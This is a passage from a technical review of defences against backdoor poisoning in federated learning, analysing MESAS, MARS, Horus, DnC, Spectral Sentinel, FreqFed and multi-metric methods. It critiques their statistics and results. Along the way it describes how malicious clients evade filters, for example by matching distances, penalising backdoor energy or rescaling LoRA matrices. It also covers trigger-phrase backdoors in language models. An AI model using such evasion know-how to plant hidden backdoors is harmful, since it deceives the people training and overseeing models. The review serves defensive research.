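| Lopsided in similar ways | 0.001 | 1.8% | 29% | 0.9 |
| Different across clients | 0.03 | 42% | over 99.9% | 0.7 |

Tests on related metrics tend to trigger together, so the true rates are probably lower. Even so, a level of 0.03 offers little protection against false alarms across hundreds of tests. This level is also the one used for the most varied client data, where a false alarm is most likely to remove a useful update.

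The strictest level, by contrast, requires a gap of 1.0, which occurs only if every distance in one list is smaller than every distance in the other. The median of 20 values normally lies halfway between the tenth and the eleventh, so both lists contain the same smallest distance and the gap cannot exceed 0.9. With IID data and 20 clients, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test therefore cannot detect anything at the level MESAS uses.

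The three-sigma rule has no significance level to tighten. With 20 honest clients and normally distributed values, at least one client exceeds the limit in about 1% of rounds for each metric. Over 114 independent metrics, this would happen in about two rounds out of three, although clustering would often remove only the one outlying client. In the experiments with nine malicious clients, only 11 honest clients remain after the malicious ones are removed. None of 11 values can lie more than 3.02 standard deviations from their mean, so these experiments are a weak test of how often the three-sigma rule raises false alarms in attack-free rounds.

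Krauß and Dmitrienko say the major limitation of MESAS is choosing the significance level. The right level depends on the clients' data, which the server cannot access.

### What MESAS achieved

The main experiments use the setting from the 2023 comparison, in which nine of the 20 clients are malicious. The table gives the attack success rate after aggregation, in percent. "Honest only" means the server averages exactly the 11 honest updates, as a perfect filter would.

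| Setting | No defence | Honest only | MESAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IID data, attack not adapted | 42.94 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| Euclidean distance matched to honest models | 83.74 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| More poisoned data, final layer matched | 63.54 | 1.85 | 1.95 |
| One main class per client, scaled updates | 63.66 | 1.40 | 1.40 |
| Random client data | 77.37 | 12.71 | 2.37 |
| Random client data, first-round model | 80.85 | 37.97 | 41.64 |

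In the default setting, MESAS matched the honest average in both attack success rate and main-task accuracy, which suggests it removed exactly the nine malicious updates. No other defence in the comparison came close to this across all the settings.

For random client data, a perfect filter would have left 12.71%, so MESAS must have made mistakes that happened to lower the figure to 2.37%, most likely by rejecting honest clients whose updates favoured the attacker's target class. Main-task accuracy was 37.52%, compared with 32.45% for the honest average, so the global model was poor in any case. Most of the 41.64% for the first-round model would have remained even with a perfect filter, so the high figure is not mainly due to mistakes by MESAS.

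MESAS also did well against other kinds of backdoor. It reduced the success rate of a label-flipping attack from 49.20% to 0.20%, and that of a clean-label attack, which puts the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, from 38.92% to 3.71%. In the clean-label test, however, Krauß and Dmitrienko report an error rate of 81%, which matches the rejection of nine of the 11 honest clients. They attribute this to an honest outlier in a round where almost half the clients were malicious. Two further attacks succeeded less than 7% of the time even without a defence, so they provide little evidence of how well MESAS works.

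The results for SqueezeNet, a smaller image classifier, are harder to explain. The paper reports only one detection error, yet the attack success rate was 10.80% with MESAS, 10.32% without a defence, and 5.82% when only honest updates were averaged. Some malicious updates therefore probably remained.

In a test on text, the attack made the model label sentences beginning with "Hey!" as negative, and MESAS identified every client correctly. The defence took an average of 24.37 seconds per round, compared with 0.12 seconds for plain averaging.

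Krauß and Dmitrienko used the largest malicious share that their assumption of an honest majority allowed. They argue that this also tests smaller shares, because MESAS removes malicious clients gradually. But if it removes all nine in one pass, it is never tested with only one or two present. The example above suggests that two malicious clients among 20 could be harder to detect than nine, at least when the malicious clients stand out in the same way on each metric.

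### Running the filter only after a warning

Rejecting honest clients is especially wasteful in rounds without an attack, so *Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Buyukates et al., 2023) filters updates only when a preliminary check suggests an attack. The server computes the cosine similarity between each local model and the previous global model, and between each local model and the same client's previous accepted model. The filter runs if any similarity is below 0.5, a threshold chosen after testing several values. It always runs in the first round, when no earlier models exist. To save computation, the server compares only the second-to-last layer.

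A cosine below 0.5 means an angle of more than 60 degrees. For a local model to differ from the global model by this angle in a given layer, its update in that layer must be at least $\sin 60^\circ\approx87\%$ as long as the global model's weight vector there. Early updates can be this large when training starts from random weights, and so can updates that an attacker has scaled up. A backdoor that changes a trained model only slightly would not trigger this comparison.

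Once the filter runs, it measures the distance $\ell_i$ from each local model to the previous global model and removes a client if

$$\ell_i>\mu+\lambda\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the distances. The server keeps unusually short updates. Han and colleagues call this a three-sigma rule, but their default is $\lambda=0.5$, which gave the best results in a test with four malicious clients among ten.

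Masking explains why a value of 3 would not work. With ten clients, no value can be more than 2.85 sample standard deviations from the mean, so the filter would never remove anyone. Four malicious clients with the same distance can reach only 1.16. Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.5 makes it possible to catch them, but if all ten clients are honest and their distances are normal, the filter removes about three of them whenever it runs. The paper's theorem bounds the probability of removing an honest client by

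$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda}\,e^{-\lambda^2/2}$$

which is 0.15% for $\lambda=3$ but 70% for $\lambda=0.5$.

The evidence on backdoors is weak. Han and colleagues tested a label-flipping attack and a model-replacement attack with one malicious client in ten. Test accuracy stayed close to that of attack-free training, but they did not report how often the backdoor worked. They also assumed that attackers do not adapt to the defence.

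In a 2026 workshop version of *Kick Bad Guys Out!*, Han, Wu and colleagues drop that assumption. They point out that malicious clients know the previous global model and can use it to prepare their updates. As an extension, they suggest comparing local models with an estimate that the server makes with Multi-Krum from the current round's models.

They also justify using a normal distribution by citing the central limit theorem, under which sums of many independent quantities are approximately normal. In their proof, the sum runs over the parameters of one model. For 270,000 independent parameters with equal variance, this would make honest clients' distances agree to within about 0.14%. Real honest distances vary much more because clients have different data, and the theorem does not imply that this variation is normal. Having at least 30 clients, a number they mention, does not make the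 individual distances normal either.

### Wasserstein distance

The methods so far reduce each client to one number before comparing clients. A server can instead keep a list of numbers for each client and compare the lists as distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other. For two lists of $n$ numbers, the server sorts both and averages the differences:

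$$W(x,y)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}|x_{(k)}-y_{(k)}|$$

where $x_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest number in $x$.

For example, three clients might have the lists A = (1, 2, 9), B = (9, 1, 2) and C = (1, 2, 3). A and B contain the same numbers in a different order, so their Wasserstein distance is 0. Both are at a distance of 2 from C, because moving the 9 to 3 is a change of 6, averaged over three numbers. Cosine similarity, however, is higher for A and C (0.92) than for A and B (0.34), because the large values of A and B are in different positions.

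The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test also compares distributions, but uses only the largest vertical gap between their cumulative curves. The Wasserstein distance is the area between those curves. In the example with nine malicious clients, moving their values ten times further away would leave the Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap at 0.9 but greatly increase the Wasserstein distance.

### Backdoor energy

*MARS* (2025) uses Wasserstein distance to compare how strongly the neurons of different local models could respond to a trigger. It defines the backdoor energy of neuron $k$ in layer $l$ as the average change in the neuron's output when the trigger is added to an input:

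$$BE_k^{(l)}=\mathbb{E}_x\,\big\|F_k^{(l)}(x)-F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x))\big\|$$

Here $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the neuron's output for input $x$, and $\delta(x)$ is the input with the trigger. The server has neither the clients' inputs nor the trigger, so it cannot calculate this quantity. The paper replaces it with an upper bound based on Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a difference between two inputs.

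The change caused by the trigger passes through the earlier layers and then through the neuron. Each step multiplies it by at most that step's Lipschitz constant, which gives

$$BE_k^{(l)}\le \|f_k^{(l)}\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}\ \prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\|f^{(i)}\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}\ \ \mathbb{E}_x\|x-\delta(x)\|$$

Only the first factor differs between neurons in the same layer, so MARS uses that factor alone to measure energy. For a linear operation, the Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, and the server can calculate it from the model alone.

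This simplification is reasonable for ranking neurons within one layer of one model. But MARS compares different clients' models and combines several layers, and the factors it drops can differ between clients and layers. The quantity is also only an upper bound. A neuron with large weights can respond strongly to a trigger or, equally, to an ordinary feature that matters for the main task.

For each client, the server joins the highest 5% of the energies from each layer into one list. It then divides the lists into two groups with K-means, which assigns each list to the nearest group centre by Wasserstein distance. If the group centres are less than 0.03 apart, the server accepts every client. Otherwise it accepts the group whose centre has the smaller norm, on the assumption that backdoored models have higher energies. This rule does not require most clients to be honest.

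The algorithm calculates a group's centre by averaging its lists position by position, which can conflict with a distance that ignores order. Averaging A and B this way gives (5, 1.5, 5.5), although both clients have the values 1, 2 and 9. Sorting the lists first gives (1, 2, 9). Both averages sum to 12, so sorting does not affect the choice between groups by size, but it can change the distance between group centres. The published algorithm does not mention sorting before averaging.

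### Results for MARS

The experiments use 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Each round includes 20 clients, exactly four of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, the 3DFed attack succeeded on 96.76% of triggered images without a defence, 97.27% with Multi-Krum, 97.50% with FLAME and 9.86% with MARS. A clean model would score about 10%, because the paper does not exclude images that already belong to the target class. MARS rejected every malicious update and no honest ones in this test.

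MARS was equally accurate when the Dirichlet parameter fell from 0.9 to 0.2, which makes the clients' data differ more, and when the share of malicious clients varied from 0% to 95%. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, MARS reduced the attack success rate from 98.54% to 0.12%, although the paper tested only a model-replacement attack on that dataset.

Most detection rates in the main comparison are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 malicious updates over ten rounds. Those rounds would also contain 160 honest updates. Rejecting none of them is a good result, but the actual false positive rate could still be nearly 2%.

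One experiment varies only the distance in MARS and tests the defense against CerP, an attack that keeps malicious models close to honest ones while adjusting the trigger. All figures are percentages.

| Distance | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 35.00 | 51.25 | 88.15 |
| Cosine | 32.50 | 58.13 | 82.05 |
| Wasserstein | 100.00 | 0.00 | 10.03 |

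With Euclidean or cosine distance, MARS rejected honest updates more often than malicious ones. The energies evidently contained enough information to identify the attackers, but those distances did not capture it well. This result supports comparing the energies as distributions, but it does not show that updates in general should be compared that way.

MARS detected every malicious update when it used only the highest energies in each layer, up to 10% of the total number, but only 77.42% of malicious updates when it used all the energies. It was less sensitive to the threshold for accepting both groups. Any value from 0.03 to 1 worked on CIFAR-10, but 0.01 caused the server to reject 42.73% of honest updates in attack-free training.

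The rule for choosing between the groups is easier to defeat than the clustering. When malicious clients trained their models with a penalty on high energy, a strong enough penalty pushed their energy below that of the honest clients. MARS then accepted every malicious update and rejected at least 97.5% of the honest ones. The groups were still distinct, so accepting the larger one restored perfect detection, but this change again requires an honest majority.

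### Divergences that ignore distance

An f-divergence compares the probabilities that two distributions give to each value:

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x Q(x)\,f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right)$$

The function $f$ determines how much each difference in probability counts. Total variation distance is the case $f(u)=\tfrac12|u-1|$. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, an f-divergence does not depend on how far apart the values are. In the earlier example, where honest clients always send 2.000 and malicious clients always send 2.001, the total variation distance is 1, but the Wasserstein distance is 0.001.

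*Fed-FA* (2023), a defence for language models, uses an f-divergence to compare the clients' data instead of their parameters, because a trigger phrase may be obvious in a client's text but have little effect on the size of its update. The server cannot see the text, so it estimates the divergence from the updates and the Hessian, which describes how the slope of the model's error varies with the parameters. The server calculates the Hessian on synthetic examples, so the comparison depends on how well they represent the clients' real text.

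### What the order of the values contains

Ignoring order helps when two malicious clients use different neurons for the same backdoor, as A and B might. But it also discards information, because all clients in a round start from the same global model and a given position means the same thing in every update. Suppose one client raises the bias for "horse" by 0.5 and lowers the bias for "dog" by 0.5, while another does the reverse. Their updates push the model in opposite directions but contain the same numbers, so their Wasserstein distance is 0 and their EUCL, COUNT, MIN and MAX values are identical.

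Combining layers discards more information. The highest 5% of values is about 26 in a layer with 512 neurons and three in a layer with 64. The larger layer therefore affects the distance between two clients more, even if the backdoor is in the smaller one. High energy in an early layer can also cancel out low energy in a later one. A server could avoid both problems by calculating a separate Wasserstein distance for each layer, but it would then have to decide how to combine the results.

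Even within one layer, the arrangement of the values matters. Consider two updates to a layer with two inputs and two outputs, where each row holds the weights of one output neuron:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices contain two ones and two zeros, so every distance between the distributions of their values is zero. The left matrix changes one output neuron in response to both inputs, while the right matrix changes a different output neuron in response to each input.

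## Spectral statistics of updates

Singular values distinguish these two matrices. They are √2 and 0 for the matrix that changes a single output neuron, and 1 and 1 for the other. Singular value decomposition writes any matrix $M$ as a sum of simple patterns:

$$M=\sum_k \sigma_k\,u_k v_k^{\top}$$

Each pattern links one combination of inputs, $v_k$, to one combination of outputs, $u_k$. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is the pattern's strength, and the squared singular values add up to the squared length of $M$.

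A server can apply singular value decomposition to two matrices. The first is one client's update to one layer, with a row for each output neuron and a column for each input. Its singular values describe how the client changed the layer. The second stacks the updates of all clients, with a row for each client and a column for each parameter, so its singular values describe how the clients differ from one another.

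### The spectrum of one client's layer

The gradient of a fully connected layer for one training example is a single pattern formed from the layer's input and the error at its output. Triggered examples share a feature and a target label, so their patterns are similar and may add up to one strong pattern in the update.

Two statistics describe how concentrated the singular values are. Subramanian and colleagues use both in FedMAST:

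$$R=\frac{\sigma_1}{\sum_j\sigma_j} \qquad\qquad H=-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k, \quad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

The top singular value ratio $R$ is the strongest pattern's share of the update. The spectral entropy $H$ is 0 if there is only one pattern and reaches its maximum, the logarithm of the number of singular values, if all patterns are equally strong. This maximum depends on the size of the layer, so the server should compare clients on the same layer.

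| Singular values | Top ratio | Share of the top two | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.61 |
| 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.39 |
| 4, 4, 1, 1, 1 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 1.39 |

One pattern becomes stronger between the first row and the second, so the top ratio rises and the entropy falls. But honest training often has a dominant pattern already. If a backdoor adds a second one, as in the third row, the top ratio falls from 0.50 to 0.36 and the entropy hardly changes. A server therefore cannot assume that a backdoor will make the spectrum more concentrated.

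These formulas use the singular values themselves, although "energy" usually refers to their squares. Squaring them would raise the top share in the second row from 50% to 80%, so results from the two conventions are not comparable.

Singular values also contain no information about which inputs and outputs a pattern connects. A client that links a trigger to "horse" can have the same spectrum as an honest client that links flashing lights to "ambulance". Reversing the sign of an entire update does not change its spectrum either.

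An ablation in the FedMAST paper suggests that the ratio and entropy from a single round are weak evidence of LGA, the attack that matches honest directions layer by layer. Without the ratios and entropies of three middle layers, FedMAST rejected 29.63% of malicious updates and 24.97% of honest ones. Adding them as an unsigned score for each round raised these rates to 34.57% and 28.53%, so most of the improvement in detection could have come from rejecting more clients of both kinds. The attack success rate with this score was still 22.74%, compared with 1.18% when FedMAST followed signed changes over rounds.

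The ratio and entropy stay the same if an attacker multiplies the whole update by ten, but the largest singular value becomes ten times as large. *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) uses such inflated values to detect attackers who scale up their updates. The update's length would also reveal this scaling, so the largest singular value is more useful when the additional change is concentrated in one pattern. Attacks against the paper's defence, FeRA, had an average success rate of about 1.67% on non-IID data, but FeRA combines six metrics, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the spectral one.

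### The Heterogeneity-Oblivious Poisoning Score

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning*, present Horus, a defence for clients that differ in both their data and their model architecture. The work appeared at the INFOCOM conference in 2026. Horus uses LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes a layer's weights $W$ and trains two thin matrices whose product modifies the layer:

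$$W'=W+BA$$

Clients send only $A$ and $B$ for the first layer and the classifier. Both matrices have rank 8 by default, so $A$ has at most eight singular values. The server calculates the Heterogeneity-Oblivious Poisoning Score from these values alone, which lets it compare layers of different shapes.

The score combines the entropy $H$ with $R_5$, the share of the five largest singular values:

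$$S=\lambda\,\big|(1-R_5)-\mu_R\big|+(1-\lambda)\left|\frac{H-\mu_H}{\sigma_H}\right|$$

Here $\mu_R$ and $\mu_H$ are the round's averages of $1-R_5$ and $H$, $\sigma_H$ is the standard deviation of the entropies, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. Zhang and colleagues use both statistics because attacks can change a spectrum in opposite ways. An attack that spreads small changes over many directions tends to raise the entropy, while one that pushes along the main directions raises the energy ratio. Taking absolute values lets the score detect both increases and decreases. Using both statistics can also help when one stays the same, as the entropy does between the last two rows of the table above.

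The entropy probably determines most of the score, because the formula standardises only that term. In an example from CIFAR-10, the energy ratio of the classifier's $A$ stayed above 90%, so $1-R_5$ stayed within 0.1 of its mean. With $\lambda=0.7$, that difference adds less than 0.07 to the score, while an entropy one standard deviation from its mean adds 0.3.

The rejection rule is also poorly suited to the experiments. The server rejects clients whose scores exceed a percentile of the round's scores, such as the 95th. At most one of ten clients can exceed the 95th percentile, but two of the ten were malicious, so the filter leaves at least one malicious client in every round. The filter can also reject an honest client when no client is malicious.

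Zhang and colleagues tested six attacks on three image datasets at three levels of data heterogeneity. Horus had the highest accuracy in 49 of the 54 combinations. On average, it outperformed the strongest competitor by 2.73 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 3.29 on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

None of these six tests measures a backdoor:

- Label flipping can serve a targeted attack, but the experiment measured only overall accuracy.
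- LIE, Min-Max and Min-Sum keep harmful updates close to honest ones in order to lower accuracy.
- The Fang attack and an attack tailored to the server's aggregation rule also aim to lower accuracy.

No input carries a trigger, and the paper reports no attack success rate, so the results do not show whether Horus stops backdoors.

The ablation shows that the choice of matrix matters. Under the Fang attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 48.37% when the server calculated the score from $A$, 37.60% with $B$, and 39.77% with both. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to $B$ varying more among honest clients, which causes the server to remove too many of them. But a percentile rule removes about the same number of clients with either matrix, so using $B$ must have led it to remove the wrong ones. The ablation doesn't test Horus without the filter. Horus also gives more weight to clients whose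 main direction agrees with the previous global direction, and removing this weighting lowered accuracy to 45.43%.

Scoring $A$ alone also has another problem. If a client multiplies one row of $A$ by ten and divides the matching column of $B$ by ten, the product $BA$ stays the same, but the spectrum of $A$ changes. For two equally strong patterns, the top ratio would rise from 0.50 to 0.91, although the client's own model behaves exactly as before. The score therefore depends on both the change itself and how LoRA divides it between the two matrices.

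### Stacking the clients' updates

The older way to use singular values is to find the direction in which clients differ most. *Manipulating the Byzantine* (Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2021) introduced a defence of this kind called Divide-and-Conquer (DnC). DnC is based on the idea that malicious updates can do damage only if they differ noticeably from honest ones in some direction.

DnC first selects 10,000 parameters at random, because decomposing millions of columns would be expensive. It subtracts the average update and finds the strongest direction $v$ of the stacked matrix. Each client's score is the squared length of its projection onto that direction:

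$$s_i=\big((\Delta_i-\mu)\cdot v\big)^2$$

The server removes a fixed number of clients with the highest scores. It can repeat the procedure with other random parameters and keep only the clients that pass every time, but the main experiments used a single repetition.

The supporting lemma concerns a mixture with a malicious share $\varepsilon$. If the variance of both groups is at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, projection separates them when their means satisfy

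$$\|\mu_B-\mu_M\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where $\mu_B$ and $\mu_M$ are the honest and malicious means. With 20% malicious clients, the means must be at least 5.5 standard deviations apart. Even then, "separates" has a loose meaning. It allows up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of each group to fall on the wrong side of a threshold, so with 40 honest clients and ten malicious ones, nearly eight honest clients could be on the malicious side.

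In tests on IID data, DnC worked well against attacks meant to degrade the model. With CIFAR-10 and AlexNet, an older image classifier, DnC lost at most 6.1 points of accuracy, while the best existing defence lost 36.8 under the strongest attack against it. On non-IID handwriting data, an attacker who saw the honest updates reduced DnC's accuracy by up to 79.3 points from 86.6%, compared with at most 12.7 points for an attacker who did not see them.

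The comparison by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that DnC is sensitive to heterogeneity. Under the Min-Max attack on CIFAR-10, DnC ranked second among nine defences at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 but last at 0.1, where clients' data differed more.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr found that malicious updates that passed the filter usually had means close to the honest mean and did little damage to accuracy. They did not test backdoors, and this argument does not apply to them, because a backdoor can succeed without lowering accuracy and may need only a small change in the right direction.

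Randomly selecting parameters can also miss a concentrated change. In the earlier ResNet-18 example, a malicious client made an additional change to 1,000 of 11 million parameters. A random sample of 10,000 parameters would contain about 0.9 of these 1,000 on average, and about 40% of samples would contain none.

A more basic limit, which also applies to principal component analysis, is that the spectrum of stacked updates adds no information beyond the updates' inner products. The squared singular values of the stacked matrix $X$ are the eigenvalues of $XX^{\top}$, the table of inner products, and DnC's projections can be computed from the same table restricted to the sampled parameters. The spectrum can still combine many weak similarities into one strong signal. The spectrum of a single client's layer does add information, because it also depends on how the client's changes are arranged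 within the layer.

### When noise hides a shared direction

To recognise an unusual singular value, the server needs to know what noise alone would produce. The Marchenko–Pastur law describes this for a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns, whose entries are independent and have mean 0 and the same variance $\sigma^2$. As $n$ and $d$ grow while $\gamma=d/n$ stays fixed, the nonzero eigenvalues of $\frac1n X^{\top}X$ fill the range between

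$$\lambda_-=\sigma^2(1-\sqrt\gamma)^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda_+=\sigma^2(1+\sqrt\gamma)^2$$

with density

$$\rho(\lambda)=\frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi\sigma^2\gamma\lambda}$$

If there are more columns than rows, the remaining eigenvalues are zero.

Now suppose that clients also differ along one fixed direction, which adds a variance of $\theta\sigma^2$. A related result, the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition, states that the largest eigenvalue rises above the noise range only if

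$$\theta>\sqrt\gamma$$

Below this threshold, the largest eigenvalue stays at the edge of the noise spectrum, and its eigenvector contains almost no information about the planted direction.

With ten clients and 270,000 parameters, $\gamma$ is 27,000 and $\sqrt\gamma$ is about 164. Noise alone gives ten nonzero eigenvalues between about 26,700 and 27,300 times $\sigma^2$. If three of the ten clients share a shift of length $L$, this adds a variance of $0.3\times0.7\times L^2$ along its direction, so the shift stands out when

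$$0.21\,L^2>164\,\sigma^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad L>28\,\sigma$$

This is a small change. The noise in one update has a length of about $520\sigma$, and the shift that the three clients share needs to be only 5.4% as long. The shift gives two malicious clients a cosine similarity of about 0.003, while independent updates have similarities of about ±0.002 by chance. The theory applies to large matrices, so these numbers are only a guide for ten clients.

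The calculation makes detection look much easier than it is, because honest updates are not independent noise. In practice, differences between honest clients are a bigger obstacle than noise. In the *MARS* experiment described earlier, the cosines between honest clients varied by far more than 0.003. Groups of clients with similar data also create strong shared directions. If four honest clients share a shift of length $L$ in another direction, they add a variance of $0.24L^2$, which is more than the three malicious clients add, so the leading direction is mainly that of the honest shift.

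The same law can describe one client's update to a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs. If the entries of the honest change are independent with standard deviation $s$, its length is $512s$ and its largest singular value is about $45s$. A single planted pattern needs a strength of at least $22.6s$ to stand out. At twice that strength, it would increase the update's length by only 0.4% but its largest singular value by about 25%, to $57s$. The top ratio would rise by about as much, while the entropy, about 6.0, would change by only 0.001. The top ratio can therefore detect a concentrated pattern that both length and entropy would miss, provided the honest update resembles noise.

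### Spectral Sentinel

*Spectral Sentinel* (Mishra, 2025) proposes using the Marchenko–Pastur law to detect malicious clients. The server calculates the eigenvalues of the stacked updates, compares their distribution with the law using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and counts eigenvalues above the expected range. If either result is suspicious, the server tries to identify and remove the malicious clients. For large models, it first compresses the matrix of updates to save memory.

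Mishra claims that honest updates follow the law even when clients have very different data, as long as each parameter has bounded variance, but this condition is too weak. Suppose each honest client independently draws one random number with mean 0 and variance 1, then sends an update in which every parameter equals that number. The clients are independent and every parameter has variance 1, but the stacked matrix has only one nonzero singular value. The law also requires the parameters within an update to be independent and to have equal variances. As explained earlier, updates from real neural networks meet neither condition.

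The proof sketch uses deviations from the average update, but the published algorithm does not subtract the average. Even without an attack, one eigenvalue is then about 11 times as large as the others if the shared part of ten honest updates has the same norm as each client's independent noise.

The formula for the expected range also appears to contain an error, defining $\gamma$ as $n/d$ instead of $d/n$. For ten clients and 270,000 parameters, this would put the upper limit at about $1.01\sigma^2$. But the variances of the 270,000 parameters add up to $270{,}000\sigma^2$, so the ten nonzero eigenvalues must average about $27{,}000\sigma^2$. The software estimates $\gamma$ from the data, so it may avoid the problem.

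According to another theorem, detection becomes impossible when $\sigma^2f^2\ge0.25$, where $f$ appears to be the share of malicious clients in the experiments. This cannot be a general limit, because multiplying every client's update by ten raises $\sigma^2$ by a factor of 100 but makes the malicious clients no harder to distinguish.

The reported results look strong. With 50 clients, 40% of them malicious, Mishra gives an average accuracy of 78.4% over 12 attacks, compared with 63.4% for the best existing defence. Detection rates are between 96.3% and 98.1% for malicious shares from 10% to 49%. Some details, however, make these figures hard to rely on:

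- Four different defences have exactly the same average accuracy of 63.4%, and another four all have 58.4%.
- The false positive rate is exactly 2.0% at all five malicious shares.
- The paper gives 8.1 GB as the memory for the full covariance matrix of a model with 22 million parameters. A matrix with 22 million rows and columns would need almost 2 million GB at four bytes per entry.

The 12 attacks in *Spectral Sentinel* include backdoors, but the paper reports accuracy instead of attack success rates. It also reports that detection falls to 73.2% when malicious clients coordinate changes that involve only a few directions in particular parts of a model, a form that a backdoor could plausibly take. The paper therefore offers little evidence that the Marchenko–Pastur law can identify disguised backdoor clients.

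### Frequencies and singular values

"Spectral" can also refer to frequencies. *FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) applies a discrete cosine transform to each client's weights. The transform describes a matrix as a sum of fixed wave patterns, from slow changes across neighbouring positions to rapid ones. The server keeps the low frequencies, clusters clients by cosine distance and averages the largest cluster.

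Singular value decomposition finds different patterns for each matrix, whereas the cosine transform uses the same waves for every matrix, so its frequencies depend on the order of the neurons. For example, the weights (1, 1, −1, −1) change slowly and (1, −1, 1, −1) change rapidly, but both lists contain the same weights and have the same singular values. The order of neurons in a fully connected layer is usually arbitrary, unlike the order of pixels in an image, where neighbours are related. The server can still compare clients because they all use the same order.

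With its usual scaling, the cosine transform is a rotation, so keeping every frequency would leave all the cosine distances unchanged. Any benefit must come from discarding the high frequencies, so FreqFed is a similarity defence that compares selected parts of the models. Fereidooni and colleagues justify this selection partly by noting that neural networks learn low frequencies first. That finding is about how a network's output varies with its input, not how its weights vary from one position to the next, so it does not explain why a backdoor should appear in the low frequencies of the weights.

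## Combining statistics and following clients over rounds

A malicious client's update can have a length, kurtosis and spectrum that are each ordinary but occur in a combination that is unusual for honest updates. The client may also deviate in the same small way in every round it joins. Several defences are based on detecting one or both of these signs.

### An unusual pair of ordinary values

Suppose a server records two statistics for each client: the length of the whole update, and the length of the part that changes the last block of layers. Clients that train harder change both, so the two statistics have a correlation of, say, 0.9. After standardising them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the server has the covariance matrix

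$$\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Client A has the values (1.5, 1.5) and client B has (1.5, −1.5). No value is more than 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, so a server that checks the statistics separately would accept both clients. The Mahalanobis distance, which ARIBA applies to kernels, takes the correlation into account:

$$D_A=\sqrt{\frac{1.5^2+1.5^2-2(0.9)(1.5)(1.5)}{1-0.9^2}}\approx1.5 \qquad D_B=\sqrt{\frac{1.5^2+1.5^2+2(0.9)(1.5)(1.5)}{1-0.9^2}}\approx6.7$$

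If the statistics were uncorrelated, both clients would be at a distance of 2.1. With the correlation, and assuming the statistics are normally distributed, about 31% of honest clients lie further out than A, but only about one in six billion lies further out than B.

This calculation assumes that the server knows the covariance matrix. If it estimates the mean and covariance from the same ten clients it is judging, no client's distance can exceed 2.85, the same limit as for a single statistic. Client B would then look much less extreme. With nine non-redundant statistics, all ten clients have a distance of exactly 2.85, so the distance cannot distinguish them. With more than nine, the estimated matrix has no inverse. The server therefore needs to use few statistics, have many clients, or take its estimates from earlier rounds.

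### Three distances and their covariance

In *Multi-metrics adaptively identifies backdoors in Federated learning* (2023), Huang, Li and colleagues compare each local model with the global model using only three statistics: Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute changes.

Manhattan distance adds information that the table of inner products lacks. In a model with 10,000 parameters, an update that changes every parameter by 0.01 has Euclidean length 1, and so does an update that changes 100 parameters by 0.1. Their Manhattan lengths are 100 and 10. Comparing an update's Euclidean and Manhattan lengths shows how concentrated the update is, much as kurtosis does.

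Huang and colleagues justify Manhattan distance differently, by proving that as the number of parameters $d$ grows, the gap between the largest and smallest Manhattan distance grows faster than the Euclidean gap by a factor of $\sqrt d$. But this factor does not help their defence, because the next step rescales each metric by its own spread.

For each metric, the server adds up the absolute differences between a client's value and everyone else's. This gives a vector $x'_i$ of three numbers, which the server combines into

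$$\delta_i=\sqrt{x_i'^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}x'_i}$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of these vectors in the current round. It then removes a fixed share of the clients, starting with the highest scores.

Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this formula does not subtract the mean, so it can reverse the ranking of two clients. Suppose two of the numbers have means of 3 and 1, measured in standard deviations, and a correlation of 0.9. A client with these average values scores 4.9. A client whose second number is two standard deviations higher scores only 3.1, although its Mahalanobis distance from the average is 4.6.

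The experiments nevertheless give good evidence for combining metrics. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in percent, for two attacks that limit the length of malicious updates. The second attack uses the rare but natural inputs from *Attack of the Tails*.

| Metrics | Length-limited attack | Length-limited attack with edge-case inputs |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 14.44 | 55.10 |
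| Manhattan | 25.56 | 64.80 |
| Euclidean | 17.78 | 54.08 |
| Cosine | 30.00 | 66.84 |
| Manhattan and Euclidean | 28.63 | 67.35 |
| Manhattan and cosine | 23.68 | 6.63 |
| Euclidean and cosine | 16.11 | 63.78 |
| All three | 0.56 | 3.06 |

Manhattan distance and cosine similarity each did worse than no defence when used alone against the edge-case attack, but together they reduced its success rate to 6.63%. We would expect this if the evidence lay in the relation between the two values. The percentages for this attack are all multiples of 1/196, so 3.06% probably means six test images out of 196.

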